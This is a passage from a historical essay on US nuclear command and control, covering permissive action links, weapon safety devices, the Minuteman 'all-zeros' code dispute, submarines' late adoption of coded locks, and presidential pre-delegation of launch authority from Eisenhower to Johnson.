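A longer code is harder to guess. Four digits give 10,000 possibilities, six give a million and twelve give a trillion. The limit on tries is at least as important, because without it a thief with enough time could try every combination of a shorter code. If a lock had one valid code and allowed ten tries, for example, the chance of guessing the code would be one in 1,000 with four digits and one in 100,000 with six.

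Category D locks accept multiple codes, so headquarters can unlock one group of weapons and keep the rest locked. If every weapon shared a single code, a president who wanted to use one battlefield missile would have to send out a number that unlocked all of them. The training codes let crews practise the procedure without unlocking anything.

The designers worried more that an intruder would bypass the lock than that he would guess the code. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory abandoned the idea of an indestructible lock and worked on a weapon that would become unusable if anyone tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and the approach was used in weapons with Category D and F locks. Peter Stein and Feaver reported in 1987 that experts believed even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without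 its code. This comes close to the protection against seizure that Wiesner had thought unattainable in 1962.

The added protection weakens the "always" side of the dilemma. A weapon that has disabled itself must go back to the factory for reassembly. A crew with a valid order could lose the weapon for the rest of the war by entering too many wrong numbers, either out of fear or because their copy of the code was garbled.

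### Safety, use control and procedure

Preventing accidents is a separate engineering problem from locking a weapon with a PAL, although people often call PALs safety devices. A Sandia report of October 1961, which the National Security Archive (2022) has published, lists four ways a nuclear weapon might go off without an order: the equipment could fail by itself, a fire or crash could make it fail, a person could set it off by mistake, or a person could set it off deliberately. Weapon safety covers the first three, and use control, which includes PALs, covers deliberate misuse.

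The crash at Goldsboro, North Carolina, nine months before that report, was purely a safety problem. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air and dropped two four-megaton bombs. The breakup pulled out pins that normally kept one of the bombs inert, and that bomb then went through much the same steps as in a real attack. Its parachute opened, and the battery for its electrical system came on. It did not explode, because the crew's arm/safe switch was still set to "safe". A later Sandia evaluation concluded that this switch alone had prevented a major catastrophe. The other bomb got less far in the arming sequence because its parachute stayed closed.

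Nobody was trying to set off a bomb in the Goldsboro crash. A coded lock might also have interrupted the circuit, but engineers design these locks to stop people, and a person's actions differ from the effects of a fire or a plane crash. To prevent accidental detonation, engineers needed a weapon that would fail predictably when burned, crushed or struck by lightning.

A strong link is a switch that keeps electrical power away from the parts that set off the explosive, and it closes only when it receives a particular signal. Sandia began designing strong links in the 1960s, and according to Sandia Lab News (2013), they are meant to make weapons safer without making them less reliable. A modern weapon has two. One responds to a signal that shows a person intends to use the weapon, and the other to the conditions of a real flight, such as the acceleration of a missile. A weak link is a part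 that the weapon can't work without and that fails early in an accident, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weak link should fail and disable the weapon before the heat damages a strong link.

The physicist Sidney Drell explained that there are two strong links because of what tests could establish about one. They gave confidence that a single link would fail to isolate the weapon in fewer than one accident in a thousand, but the official requirement is fewer than one in a million. Multiplying the two links' failure probabilities gives that figure, assuming, as with commanders and sensors, that they don't fail from a common cause.

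A PAL code must be secret, whereas the signal for a strong link only has to be so unusual that a short circuit or a lightning strike will almost never produce it. The American government generally treats strong-link signals as unclassified. Secrecy is probably the clearest difference between the two devices, although they overlap in practice. A sensor that waits for a missile's acceleration also hinders a thief who has stolen the warhead without the missile, and the Defense Department's manual calls use control and safety "inseparable".

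Safety devices can interfere with "always" as well. The historian Chuck Hansen describes a wire that designers put inside the W47, a warhead for submarine missiles, to keep it from exploding by accident. The wire had to be pulled out to arm the warhead, but it tended to break after some time in storage. Until the laboratories redesigned the warhead, much of the American submarine fleet carried weapons that might not have worked.

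The third kind of protection is procedure. The 1961 Sandia report recommended both coded controls and a two-person rule for access to weapons. A rule is inexpensive and works with weapons too small or too old for a lock, but it depends on people obeying it and gives no protection once a thief has taken the weapon. Engineers sometimes built the rule into the equipment. Bombers had one switch for arming their bombs, which safety experts thought was too easy to use. They added another in a different part of the cockpit so that a second crew member had to confirm the intention to drop a bomb.

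Officers did not always welcome such help. When Sandia's engineers presented their flight sensors to the Air Force as "goofproofers", the officers replied bluntly that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the Stevens history.

### What a lock cannot do

A PAL checks only whether a code is correct, so it gives no protection against a mistake by the president. *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1975 study for Congress, confirms that the president has sole authority over nuclear use. If Brzezinski had woken Carter during the false alarm and Carter had believed him, the resulting order would have been genuine, headquarters would have been right to send the codes, and the locks would have opened as designed.

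The military's main objection was that the unlock code might not reach troops in wartime. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and about to become NATO's commander, raised it with Holifield's committee in September 1962. He accepted that locks were useful where allies might get hold of a weapon. But he said communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and he did not want American troops left with unusable weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters or cut a line. He warned that a hastily developed lock could in effect disarm the United States.

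Wiesner had already answered this in May. He argued that the code could be sent wherever an order to fire could, and that any system of control needs a way to send that order. If the danger became great enough, leaders could release the codes to the American custodians in the field, making the weapons as ready as they had been before the locks. He also reported general agreement that the lock's hardware was simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable.

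The first part of his answer holds as long as the code and the order are sent together. Suppose an order has an 80% chance of getting through. If the code is in the same message, the lock doesn't change that figure. If the code has to come from another headquarters by a separate route, also with an 80% chance, the crew receives both only 64% of the time. The code system's designers can avoid much of that loss.

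They can do less about the 20% of cases in which no order arrives. A crew that is cut off has the means to fire an unlocked weapon but not a locked one. Whether this is a failure depends on what the government wants the crew to do. If only a fresh order from the president can make a launch legitimate, the lock has worked as intended. But Eisenhower had authorized some commanders to act when they could not reach him, and a commander with that authority but no code would have been legally entitled to use weapons that he could not unlock.

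Releasing the codes early would solve this problem, but it would also remove the protection against misuse by troops in a crisis, which was one reason for the locks. Leaders would have to act on a warning and send the codes before an attack cut their communications. They could change the codes again if the crisis passed, provided they could still reach the weapons.

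## Weapons left without locks or with the codes at hand

Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe despite General Lemnitzer's warning about broken communications. But the armed forces took about thirty-five years to bring the whole arsenal under coded control. The missile submarines, the weapons most likely to survive a Soviet first strike, came last. The dates roughly show how much readiness commanders and presidents would risk in return for control.

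| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1959 | Engineers try out mechanical combination locks on some weapons in Europe |
| June 1962 | Kennedy orders locks for all weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe |
| August 1963 | The Pentagon puts off a decision on PALs for Minuteman missiles |
| July 1964 | The Pentagon sends the White House a modified installation schedule running to 1966 |
| 1974 | Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learns that many tactical weapons still have no PAL |
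| 1976 | The armed forces finish fitting the tactical weapons |
| 1977 | Minuteman crews begin to need an unlocking code from outside |
| 1981 | About half the American weapons in Europe still have only mechanical locks |
| 1996 or 1997 | The Navy finishes fitting coded devices to its missile submarines |

### Late locks in Europe

When the Cuban missile crisis began four months after Kennedy's order, some weapons had PALs, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which were in Turkish hands, did not. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs order the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. This was a poor substitute for a code because it relied on American troops destroying an ally's missiles during a crisis.

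The Joint Chiefs had been unenthusiastic about locks from the start. "No single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness," they argued, and they thought the weapons in Europe were safe enough for the job they had to do. Officials tried to reduce the military's resistance by changing the device's name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link", which sounded less restrictive.

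A month before the European programme was due to finish, the Department of Defense (1964) sent McGeorge Bundy a new schedule, with requirements for each weapon system through 1966. The work was still unfinished in 1974, when two NATO members, almost certainly Greece and Turkey, fought each other. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary, recounts in his memoir *At the Abyss* that Schlesinger learned during the fighting how many tactical weapons had no PAL, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted those weapons. This was close to the "Colonel's Revolt" that Congressman Holifield had feared in 1962.

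The armed forces finished installing the locks two years later, twelve years after the original deadline, and many of the locks were still the simple mechanical kind. The programme was late even though a president had ordered it and given it the highest priority, and no general had openly refused. The defense secretary found out about the delay only because of an emergency.

A lock on the warhead also did not control who could launch the missile. In the 1980s William Stevens, the Sandia safety engineer, formally dissented from the Army's plan for the Pershing II, a missile bound for Europe. The missile's computerised exercises ran the countdown to one second before takeoff, and Stevens feared that someone could turn an exercise into a deliberate launch. According to the National Security Archive, an Army captain who had worked at Sandia solved the problem with a device in the missile's first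 stage that needed a coded signal.

### The Minuteman code

Minuteman missiles stood in silos on American soil, where no ally could reach them, but civilian officials worried about them too. In 1961, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara prompted the Air Force to set up a study group under James Fletcher, an aerospace executive. The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) recommended a system that would keep every missile disabled until a separate enabling order arrived from outside. The group also wanted a screen between the two launch officers, and research into how people behave when confined underground and exposed to repeated false alarms. It thought the Air Force could have adopted all its safety proposals two or three years earlier.

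An enabling order controls the crew only if the crew cannot enable the missile without it. Two years later, the Department of Defense had still not decided whether to add a coded lock, and it postponed the decision until a feasibility report was ready (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, memorandum of 10 August 1963).

Bruce Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and, according to the National Park Service, was a launch officer responsible for ten Minuteman missiles, with backup responsibility for forty more. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that the missiles had locks but everyone knew the combination, which Strategic Air Command (SAC) had set to eight zeros. The checklist required crews to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit. Blair thought SAC worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock getting in the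 way of a real order.

Blair told this to McNamara, who believed he had personally seen to the locks. "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," McNamara replied, and asked who had authorised it. His reaction suggests that a defense secretary could leave office believing in a safeguard that did nothing. His memory is weak evidence of when the locks were installed, because he was speaking some forty years later and his own department was still postponing the decision in 1963.

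The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Air Force whether the story was true. The Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, as quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) quotes a slightly longer version, "to enable or launch". The difference matters a little because enabling and launching are separate steps. Enabling prepares the missile to recognise a launch command, which the crew then send by turning their keys. Blair's claim was about enabling. Headlines about a "launch code" of eight zeros overstate it, because the zeros alone would not have fired a missile.

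In either version the Air Force denied that anyone had used such a code, which leaves open whether the dials were set to zero. But according to Blair, Congress was told in the same document that crews in the 1970s already had to receive a code before a launch, which contradicts the core of his claim. Both sides may be right about the zeros. According to the 1973 crew manual, turning the enable switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel. The equipment may have held a real code all along, and eight zeros may have been only the dial setting that released it. If so, Blair mistook the dial setting for the code but was right that the lock withheld nothing from the crew.

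His documents support him on that point. The 1973 manual has the dials at 00000000 "under normal conditions", which might allow another setting in war, but the launch checklist included no step for dialling one. The crew simply turned a switch 45 degrees. A manual of March 1978 does tell them to insert an unlock code. The two manuals cover different models of the missile, Minuteman II and Minuteman III, so they do not by themselves prove that the procedure changed, but SAC's official history for 1977 records the change. It describes the removal of the enable code from the control centres to end their "independent launch capability". From then on, the code would arrive in the launch order. The Air Force's account of the 1970s to Congress therefore fits only the last years of the decade.

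The evidence is thinner for the 1960s. Blair's service began in 1972. He writes that thousands of former crew members could confirm his account, but he names none of them. Nextgov dates the all-zero codes from 1962, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's indecision in 1963.

The danger was real but smaller than the story suggests. The force grew to 1,000 missiles and each crew controlled ten, so about a hundred crews were on duty at any time. According to the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force told Congress that a launch needs commands from two separate control centres. If that rule already applied in Blair's time, a rogue crew would have needed a second crew to join it. But no technical obstacle would have stopped two crews that wrongly believed war had begun.

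SAC gave up this arrangement to save money. It had long wanted fewer missile crews. Each crew would then go on alert more often, and SAC proposed to let one officer sleep during a shift. That would break the two-person rule, so SAC chose to require a code that neither officer had, to stop the one who was awake from launching alone. Blair had been pressing the Air Force since 1974 to activate the locks as a barrier against terrorists, but the official history attributes the change to Rivet Save, the crew-saving programme. The National Security Agency now supplies the launch and enable codes, and missile squadrons replace them every year, according to MilitarySpot.

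### Submarines without an outside code

Until the mid-1990s, a submarine crew could physically launch without a code from outside, although a legitimate launch required an outside order. The Navy relied on procedure rather than a code. The captain and the executive officer both had to agree that the order was genuine. A launch also required several keys, announcements over the public address system and the participation of most of the crew.

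A deranged captain could hardly complete these procedures alone. They gave less protection against a shared mistake, because if the senior officers wrongly accepted an order, an honest crew would help them carry it out.

These safeguards also worked only if nobody could bypass them. Fletcher's group had suspected in 1961 that Polaris, the first American ballistic missile for submarines, had safety problems like Minuteman's. A safety review of the later Polaris A-3 found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with metal shields around the launch circuits and send a missile into powered flight. The Navy proposed some changes, but Richard Shay, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, thought them inadequate, and the Pentagon's senior official for atomic matters agreed. The Navy had to make changes across the fleet that cost millions of dollars.

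In the 1980s outsiders began to press for PALs on the newer Trident submarines, and Harvard's Kennedy School held a conference on the subject in February 1986. Jerry Miller, who had taken part in a 1961 war game about Polaris at SAC's headquarters, attacked the idea in a letter to The Submarine Review in about 1987. He thought the critics did not understand the "special trust and confidence" placed in officers. If a PAL made Trident much less reliable, he wrote, it would contribute less to deterrence. He was frank that money was also a concern, since a more successful system could expect a larger share of the budget. He did not show that a PAL would make Trident less reliable, but suggested that some young lieutenants build a model to find out.

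The change came after the Cold War. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney set up a committee on nuclear fail-safe measures under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and it reported in 1992. Its task included checking whether the command system could both guard against unauthorised use and ensure timely execution, the two requirements of the always/never dilemma. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI)'s *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes the unclassified parts. The committee studied both coded locks for all nuclear weapons at sea and devices that would destroy a missile after launch.

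The Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994) recommended coded control devices on every nuclear system, including submarines, by 1997, and better locks on Minuteman III missiles and B-52 bombers. The Navy met the deadline. On missile submarines, a key needed for launch is now kept in a safe, and the crew doesn't have the combination until it arrives with the launch order. The device probably locks the launch equipment and not the warhead, so it may not be a permissive action link (PAL) in the narrow sense, but it also keeps the crew from using the weapons without authorization. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) found little public evidence on what became of the destruct devices. Congress ordered another fail-safe review in 2022, which ended in 2024.

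### Why the weapons most needed for retaliation came last

The usual explanation for the Navy's exemption is that a submarine might lose contact with its commanders. That fear was reasonable, since the once-secret studies Blair (2014) describes all found that a small number of Soviet weapons could decapitate the United States. As late as the mid-1980s, Donald Latham, the Pentagon official in charge of command and communications systems, argued that they should be able to last at least six months, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article (1988).

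But Wiesner's answer to Lemnitzer, that the code can be sent with the order, holds even for the slow radio links to submarines. Ashton Carter wrote in 1987 that very low frequency radio, which can reach a submarine under water, ran at the speed of a slow teletype. Extremely low frequency radio carried about one bit a minute. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so sending it would take about 20 minutes on the slower link and probably seconds on the faster one.

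A Soviet planner could not be sure that a submarine captain with working missiles and a destroyed country would do nothing if no order arrived. That uncertainty may have helped to deter an attack, and a lock would have removed it. This is a coherent reason to leave submarines unlocked, but it means letting officers keep an ability that they have no right to use.

The fear of losing communications is a weaker explanation for the Minuteman codes being set to zeros. SAC accepted an outside code in 1977 to save on crews, even though the Soviet threat remained. Its communications may have improved by then, but if losing them had been an overriding worry, saving on staff should not have been enough to persuade SAC.

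SAC did take accidental launch seriously where the remedy barely interfered with its ability to launch. In its 1962 manual, it warned crews that one type of alarm meant about half the conditions for a launch were in place, and told them to recalibrate the missile, which would delay a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. Blair adds that security teams sometimes parked a truck on the silo, hoping it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. These measures applied only to a missile that was already malfunctioning, whereas a coded lock would have impeded every valid order.

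The services wanted to run their own weapons, which explains how the all-zero codes could last so long without a defense secretary noticing. It explains less about the submarines, whose lack of PALs was no secret. Civilians could overrule the Navy when they cared enough, as they did over the Polaris circuits, so presidents must have been content with the submarines' exemption or unwilling to fight over it.

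Cost is a weak explanation for leaving weapons without locks. Kennedy's whole programme to lock the weapons in Europe was to cost about $23 million. The Air Force left out the equipment that would have let B-1 bomber crews operate PALs from the cockpit, apparently to save money, but Minuteman got its lock because of a wish to save money.

Confidence in American crews mattered more, though it was not always well founded. General Horace Wade, who had served under SAC's commander Thomas Power, later said he "used to worry that General Power was not stable". In 1989 a technician on the submarine *Alaska* who would have helped carry out an order to fire its missiles murdered an elderly couple. The Navy reviewed his records and reportedly found no fault with how it had screened him. He could not have launched anything alone, but the case shows that screening can miss a dangerous person.

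The most informative case is the Navy's depth charges, whose PALs were active only when the weapons came ashore. The same service held the same weapons at sea and on land, but a thief or a foreign soldier had a better chance of reaching them on land. This fits Feaver's (2017) testimony that in the later Cold War PALs protected weapons in remote places close to potential battlefields. The government was much slower to install locks against its own officers than against outsiders.

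Locking the weapons in Europe also carried less risk. If a code failed to arrive, NATO might lose the use of some battlefield weapons, but the Soviet Union would still face American bombers, missiles and submarines. The same failure with the submarines' codes might prevent any retaliation at all. The weapons that were easiest to steal were mostly not the ones that guaranteed retaliation, so for fifteen years the United States could tighten control in Europe without affecting that guarantee.

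The United States locked its submarines' weapons only when it no longer expected to need them at short notice. By 1992, Kirkpatrick's committee judged that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared. The drawback is that a submarine crew that receives no message can no longer fire, even if it knows that its country has been destroyed.

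## Pre-delegation: American launch authority granted in advance

Pre-delegation is an older way to deal with lost communications. A president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies, so that they can act lawfully when no order can reach them. Eisenhower approved such arrangements between 1956 and 1959, Kennedy and Johnson kept them, and the government hid the details for about four decades.

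Senior officers had wanted launch authority in advance for years. In 1950 General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command (SAC), argued that they had to be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. According to Feaver and Geers, he later believed he had gained this authority in practice, though no president had yet put it in writing.

### Nuclear weapons against bombers

The first written authority covered air defence. In February 1955 a panel led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised Eisenhower to make nuclear warheads the main weapon against Soviet bombers. High, fast aircraft were hard to hit, but a nuclear blast would destroy one even if the missile missed by some distance. The panel also asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", because the time between detecting the bombers and having to fire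 would be short and confused. It thought the danger to people below was slight, because all the defensive warheads together would have about the explosive power of one strategic weapon. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) reproduces the advice.

Eisenhower signed the advance authorisation in April 1956. The arrangement was supposed to be secret, but the following year General Earle Partridge, who commanded the continental air defences, explained it in a magazine interview that the Pentagon had cleared. He said he needed the president's permission to fire an atomic rocket, but the president had already given it for use against any hostile aircraft in the system. Partridge expected to be on the phone to people "when the thing went off".

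By 1961 nuclear air defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal. During the Cuban missile crisis, senior defence officials wanted to answer any bomber attack with conventional weapons only, and did not realise how completely the plans relied on nuclear ones. The historian Christopher Bright, whose research established both facts, suggests that air defence weapons may have been among the most dangerous in the arsenal, because they were so widespread and officers could fire them without asking permission.

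Nuclear air-defence weapons were probably the most likely to go off by mistake, but a mistake with one would have done less harm than a mistake with a bomber or a missile. Feaver and Geers point out that a defensive warhead would explode mainly over the United States or Canada, while an offensive one would explode on enemy territory and create strong pressure to escalate. A defensive weapon is also useless unless it is fired within minutes. Feaver and Geers therefore consider the case for advance authority much stronger in air defence than in retaliation.

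### Drafting the wider authority

Eisenhower had already asked the State and Defense Departments for a broader policy. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, describes a draft of February 1957 under which a commander could act if he could not get a decision from the president, or if he judged that there was no time for one. The second condition is much looser, because the commander decides whether he has met it. The draft excluded minor attacks, limited him to the necessary weapons and military targets, and required him to report to the president at once.

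Within the State Department, Smith and Bowie (1957), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept advance authority for SAC in case a nuclear attack prevented communication with the president. Eisenhower signed the authorisation a week later, on 22 May 1957.

It added three emergencies to the existing one, air attack: an attack on the United States from the sea, an attack by Soviet or Chinese forces on American forces abroad or at sea, and a nuclear attack on the continental United States. The new parts would take effect only after the Pentagon wrote detailed instructions, the State Department agreed to them and Eisenhower approved them. This took until 1959, largely because Eisenhower kept finding fault with the wording.

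At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. Dulles worried that allied governments would hear of the instructions and try to restrict the use of American weapons on their soil. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Burr (2001) summarises the discussion in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

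James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed the next draft that September. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, he found that under this draft a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port would count as an attack, and a commander could assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked what would happen if the aircraft or submarine belonged to a Middle Eastern country. He also noted that permission to hit attacking forces inside the Soviet bloc could amount to retaliation once the weapons had a long enough range.

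Eisenhower raised a similar problem in December. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President, and Department of State*, he imagined an enemy submarine firing two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, and asked whether the commander would then decide to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also mentioned the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft had sunk in China in 1937, as the sort of incident that must not escalate. Officials assured him that commanders could not pursue an attacker into the Soviet Union unless the United States itself had been attacked. They added that the paper before him set out only principles, and that he would approve each commander's instructions separately. He kept the paper to study it further.

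Earlier in the same meeting, Eisenhower had complained of a growing lack of control over nuclear weapons. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that spreading them among bases did reduce control, but that weapons kept elsewhere might not arrive in time. Eisenhower approved the dispersal plan anyway.

In November 1959, two years after accepting the principle of pre-delegation, Eisenhower was still rewriting the instructions. He told Thomas Gates, the deputy defense secretary, that he wanted to avoid any language "giving license" to commanders, and he asked Gates to brief them so that all would be of "one mind." He was reluctant mostly because he worried about how a general might read the wording.

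### What the 1959 instructions allowed

The drafters called the recipients Authorizing Commanders, and they included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command. The secretary of defense could also order retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States if he could not reach the president or a successor.

A commander could use pre-delegated authority to defend American forces abroad only if a major force came under major attack. The enemy had to have attacked the forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective" (National Security Archive, 2001), but the attack did not have to be nuclear. Burr gives the example of Soviet-bloc tanks and infantry overrunning American troops in West Germany. The American commander in Europe could then have used nuclear weapons first, on his own authority.

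Retaliation for an attack on the United States had stricter conditions. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the partly censored instructions to the bomber and missile force. The president would normally give the order. SAC's commander could give it only if a nuclear attack had occurred, prescribed procedures had confirmed it, and he could not communicate with the Joint Chiefs. He could strike only the enemy identified as responsible, and had to respect any agreement with a country from which he launched.

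The Atlantic commander's instructions told him to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them all in an emergency. Only if they all failed, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, "may you assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". This rule treats silence as evidence of war, which is how a fail-deadly force behaves. Censors removed the words just before this passage, and those words may have required further evidence. Read alone, the rule is less strict than what Eisenhower had asked for, which was that a commander "knew in fact that the nuclear attack had occurred".

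All these commanders could use nuclear weapons only in "circumstances of grave necessity", and each had to make sure he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority lapsed as soon as he could reach the president or a successor. The Atlantic commander also had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, but he could not recall a missile once he had fired it.

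### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

On 19 January 1961, the day before the inauguration, Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster showed Kennedy a book containing the advance authorisations. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) recounts that the book was in the emergency satchel later known as the Football. Later that month McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Soviet military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises.

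Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, also disliked the pre-delegation instructions. In January 1963 he told other officials that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve an updated version, and Johnson did, understanding it to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) documents both of McNamara's positions but does not explain why he changed his mind.

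Six months later pre-delegation became an election issue. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, discussed it publicly, and Johnson responded in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told him that the claim was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception". The next day, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* summarised what commanders could do.

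| Emergency | Contact with the president | What the commander could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or through space | Not needed if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not needed if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
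| Nuclear attack on the United States that has already happened | The commander must make every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces abroad or at sea | The commander must make every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Bundy attributed the difference between the first two rows and the others to Eisenhower, who thought a decision was much less serious when the weapons would hit only military forces. The qualification in the last row is significant because a general in Europe who expected to lose his headquarters within minutes could soon stop trying to telephone Washington.

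Johnson never corrected what he had said in Seattle. Presidents are supposed to publish their delegations of authority in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but Feaver and Geers note that no president did so for nuclear weapons.

### Furtherance

By March 1964 the instructions were code-named Furtherance. They covered who would give the order if the president was dead or missing, and at least some of the answers were improvised. At a briefing that month, an aide noted that power would pass to the vice president and then to McNamara, but there was no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House came next.

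The instructions also had a much worse flaw, and on 14 October 1968 Johnson's advisers asked him to change them. The minutes, published as the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), record that the orders called for a "full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" if the United States came under attack and the president was dead or could not be found, no matter which country had attacked or whether the attack was small or accidental. The orders also called for a nuclear reply to a conventional attack.

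The advisers recommended that commanders be allowed to respond in a limited way and against only one country, and that they answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. "This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy. The military chiefs all agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

The minutes are hard to reconcile with the earlier documents. In 1959 SAC's commander could retaliate only against the enemy responsible, and Bundy's 1964 summary mentions a strike on the Soviet Union but none on China. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, suggests that the 1964 instructions did not explicitly tell commanders to spare China. The first unified American war plan, completed in 1960, had treated the whole communist bloc as one target. Later versions let the president leave countries out, but a general acting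 in his place may have had no clear instruction to do so. If so, the careful limits on who could act and when were of little use, because the plan itself was so indiscriminate.

Burr calls the old response automatic, which is slightly misleading because an officer still had to order it. He also sees the new rule on conventional attacks as a step towards a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. This claims more than the evidence supports, because the rule applied only when the president was gone, and a living president could still have ordered a first strike.

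### Ellsberg and the major at Kunsan

The revised instructions of 1968 also passed a commander's "personal authority" to someone else if he was himself dead or out of reach. Burr reports that this applied to the heads of SAC, air defence, and the European and Pacific commands. Delegation could therefore go at least one step below the officers the president had chosen.

Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, said that pre-delegation had gone much further. He had questioned commanders in the field for the White House and the Defense Department. In 1977 he told reporters that he had seen an authorisation for the commander in the Pacific, handwritten by Eisenhower. He also described a major at Kunsan in South Korea who in 1960 had twelve aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and targets in Russia and China. The New Zealand newspaper The Press reported his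 account in *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977).

In Ellsberg's account, which he retold in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), the Pacific was especially prone to this because contact with Washington or the regional headquarters in Hawaii failed regularly. An officer who often could not reach his superiors had good reason to want his own authority to launch. Under a rule that treated lost contact as a sign of war, an ordinary radio failure at a tense moment would have been very dangerous.

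The documents support the part of Ellsberg's story that concerns senior commanders. Eisenhower expected six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and the Pacific commander was among the recipients by 1968. A letter from Eisenhower to the Pacific commander is quite plausible, but the one Ellsberg described is not among the released papers.

Lay quotes the 1957 authorisation as extending no lower than the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, who were all generals or admirals. The documents don't support the idea that a president gave launch authority to a major. Eisenhower was uneasy even about delegating to these senior commanders. According to the National Security Archive, he objected in December 1958 to passing authority to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific approval.

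But Ellsberg himself was more careful than the headline, saying that the major "felt he could order these planes into action". That describes what an officer believed, and perhaps what he was physically able to do. Coded locks had barely reached Europe in 1960, so the bombs in Korea almost certainly had none. Ellsberg's evidence is one man's recollection, but it concerns how officers far from Washington understood their orders, which presidential papers would not reveal. Eisenhower's secrecy may have made misunderstandings more likely, since nobody below the top commanders could read the limits he had set.

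### The case for advance authority

Feaver and Geers set out the strongest argument for pre-delegation by comparing it with the alternatives. If the president dies, authority passes by law to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, the senior senator of the majority party and the cabinet. A nuclear attack on Washington could kill most of them at once, and few of the survivors would know anything about the war plans.

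The government could instead let military command pass automatically down the chain, from the defense secretary to the highest-ranking officer and so on. Feaver and Geers doubt that civilian leaders would agree to this or that the Supreme Court would allow it. If links to several of these people failed, came back and failed again, more than one person could also be giving orders as commander in chief.

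Pre-delegation avoids much of this. The commander carries out a decision that the president has already made, so the order remains legal. Pre-delegation also costs almost nothing, whereas a communications network that could survive every imaginable attack would be prohibitively expensive and might be impossible to build.

However, a president has to foresee emergencies that nobody has experienced. Tight conditions may not fit the war that happens, and loose ones give generals wide discretion over nuclear weapons. Civilians might accept the loss of some forces to keep a war from spreading, while an officer who is about to lose those forces may want to use them first. Returning control would be very hard in the middle of a nuclear exchange. Feaver and Geers also warn that leaders and officers can come to understand the rules differently without noticing. Ellsberg's major may have been an example.

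### Why it conflicts with coded locks

The decisive objection to pre-delegation is that a commander who may be unable to reach his superiors must already hold everything needed to make a launch order look genuine. A bomber pilot or missile officer can check that the order has the right codes, but not whether the president is dead or a submarine has really attacked a carrier. If the commander sends the order without meeting the conditions, the crews can't tell. Eisenhower spent two years refining those conditions, but whether they were followed depended entirely on the commander's conscience.

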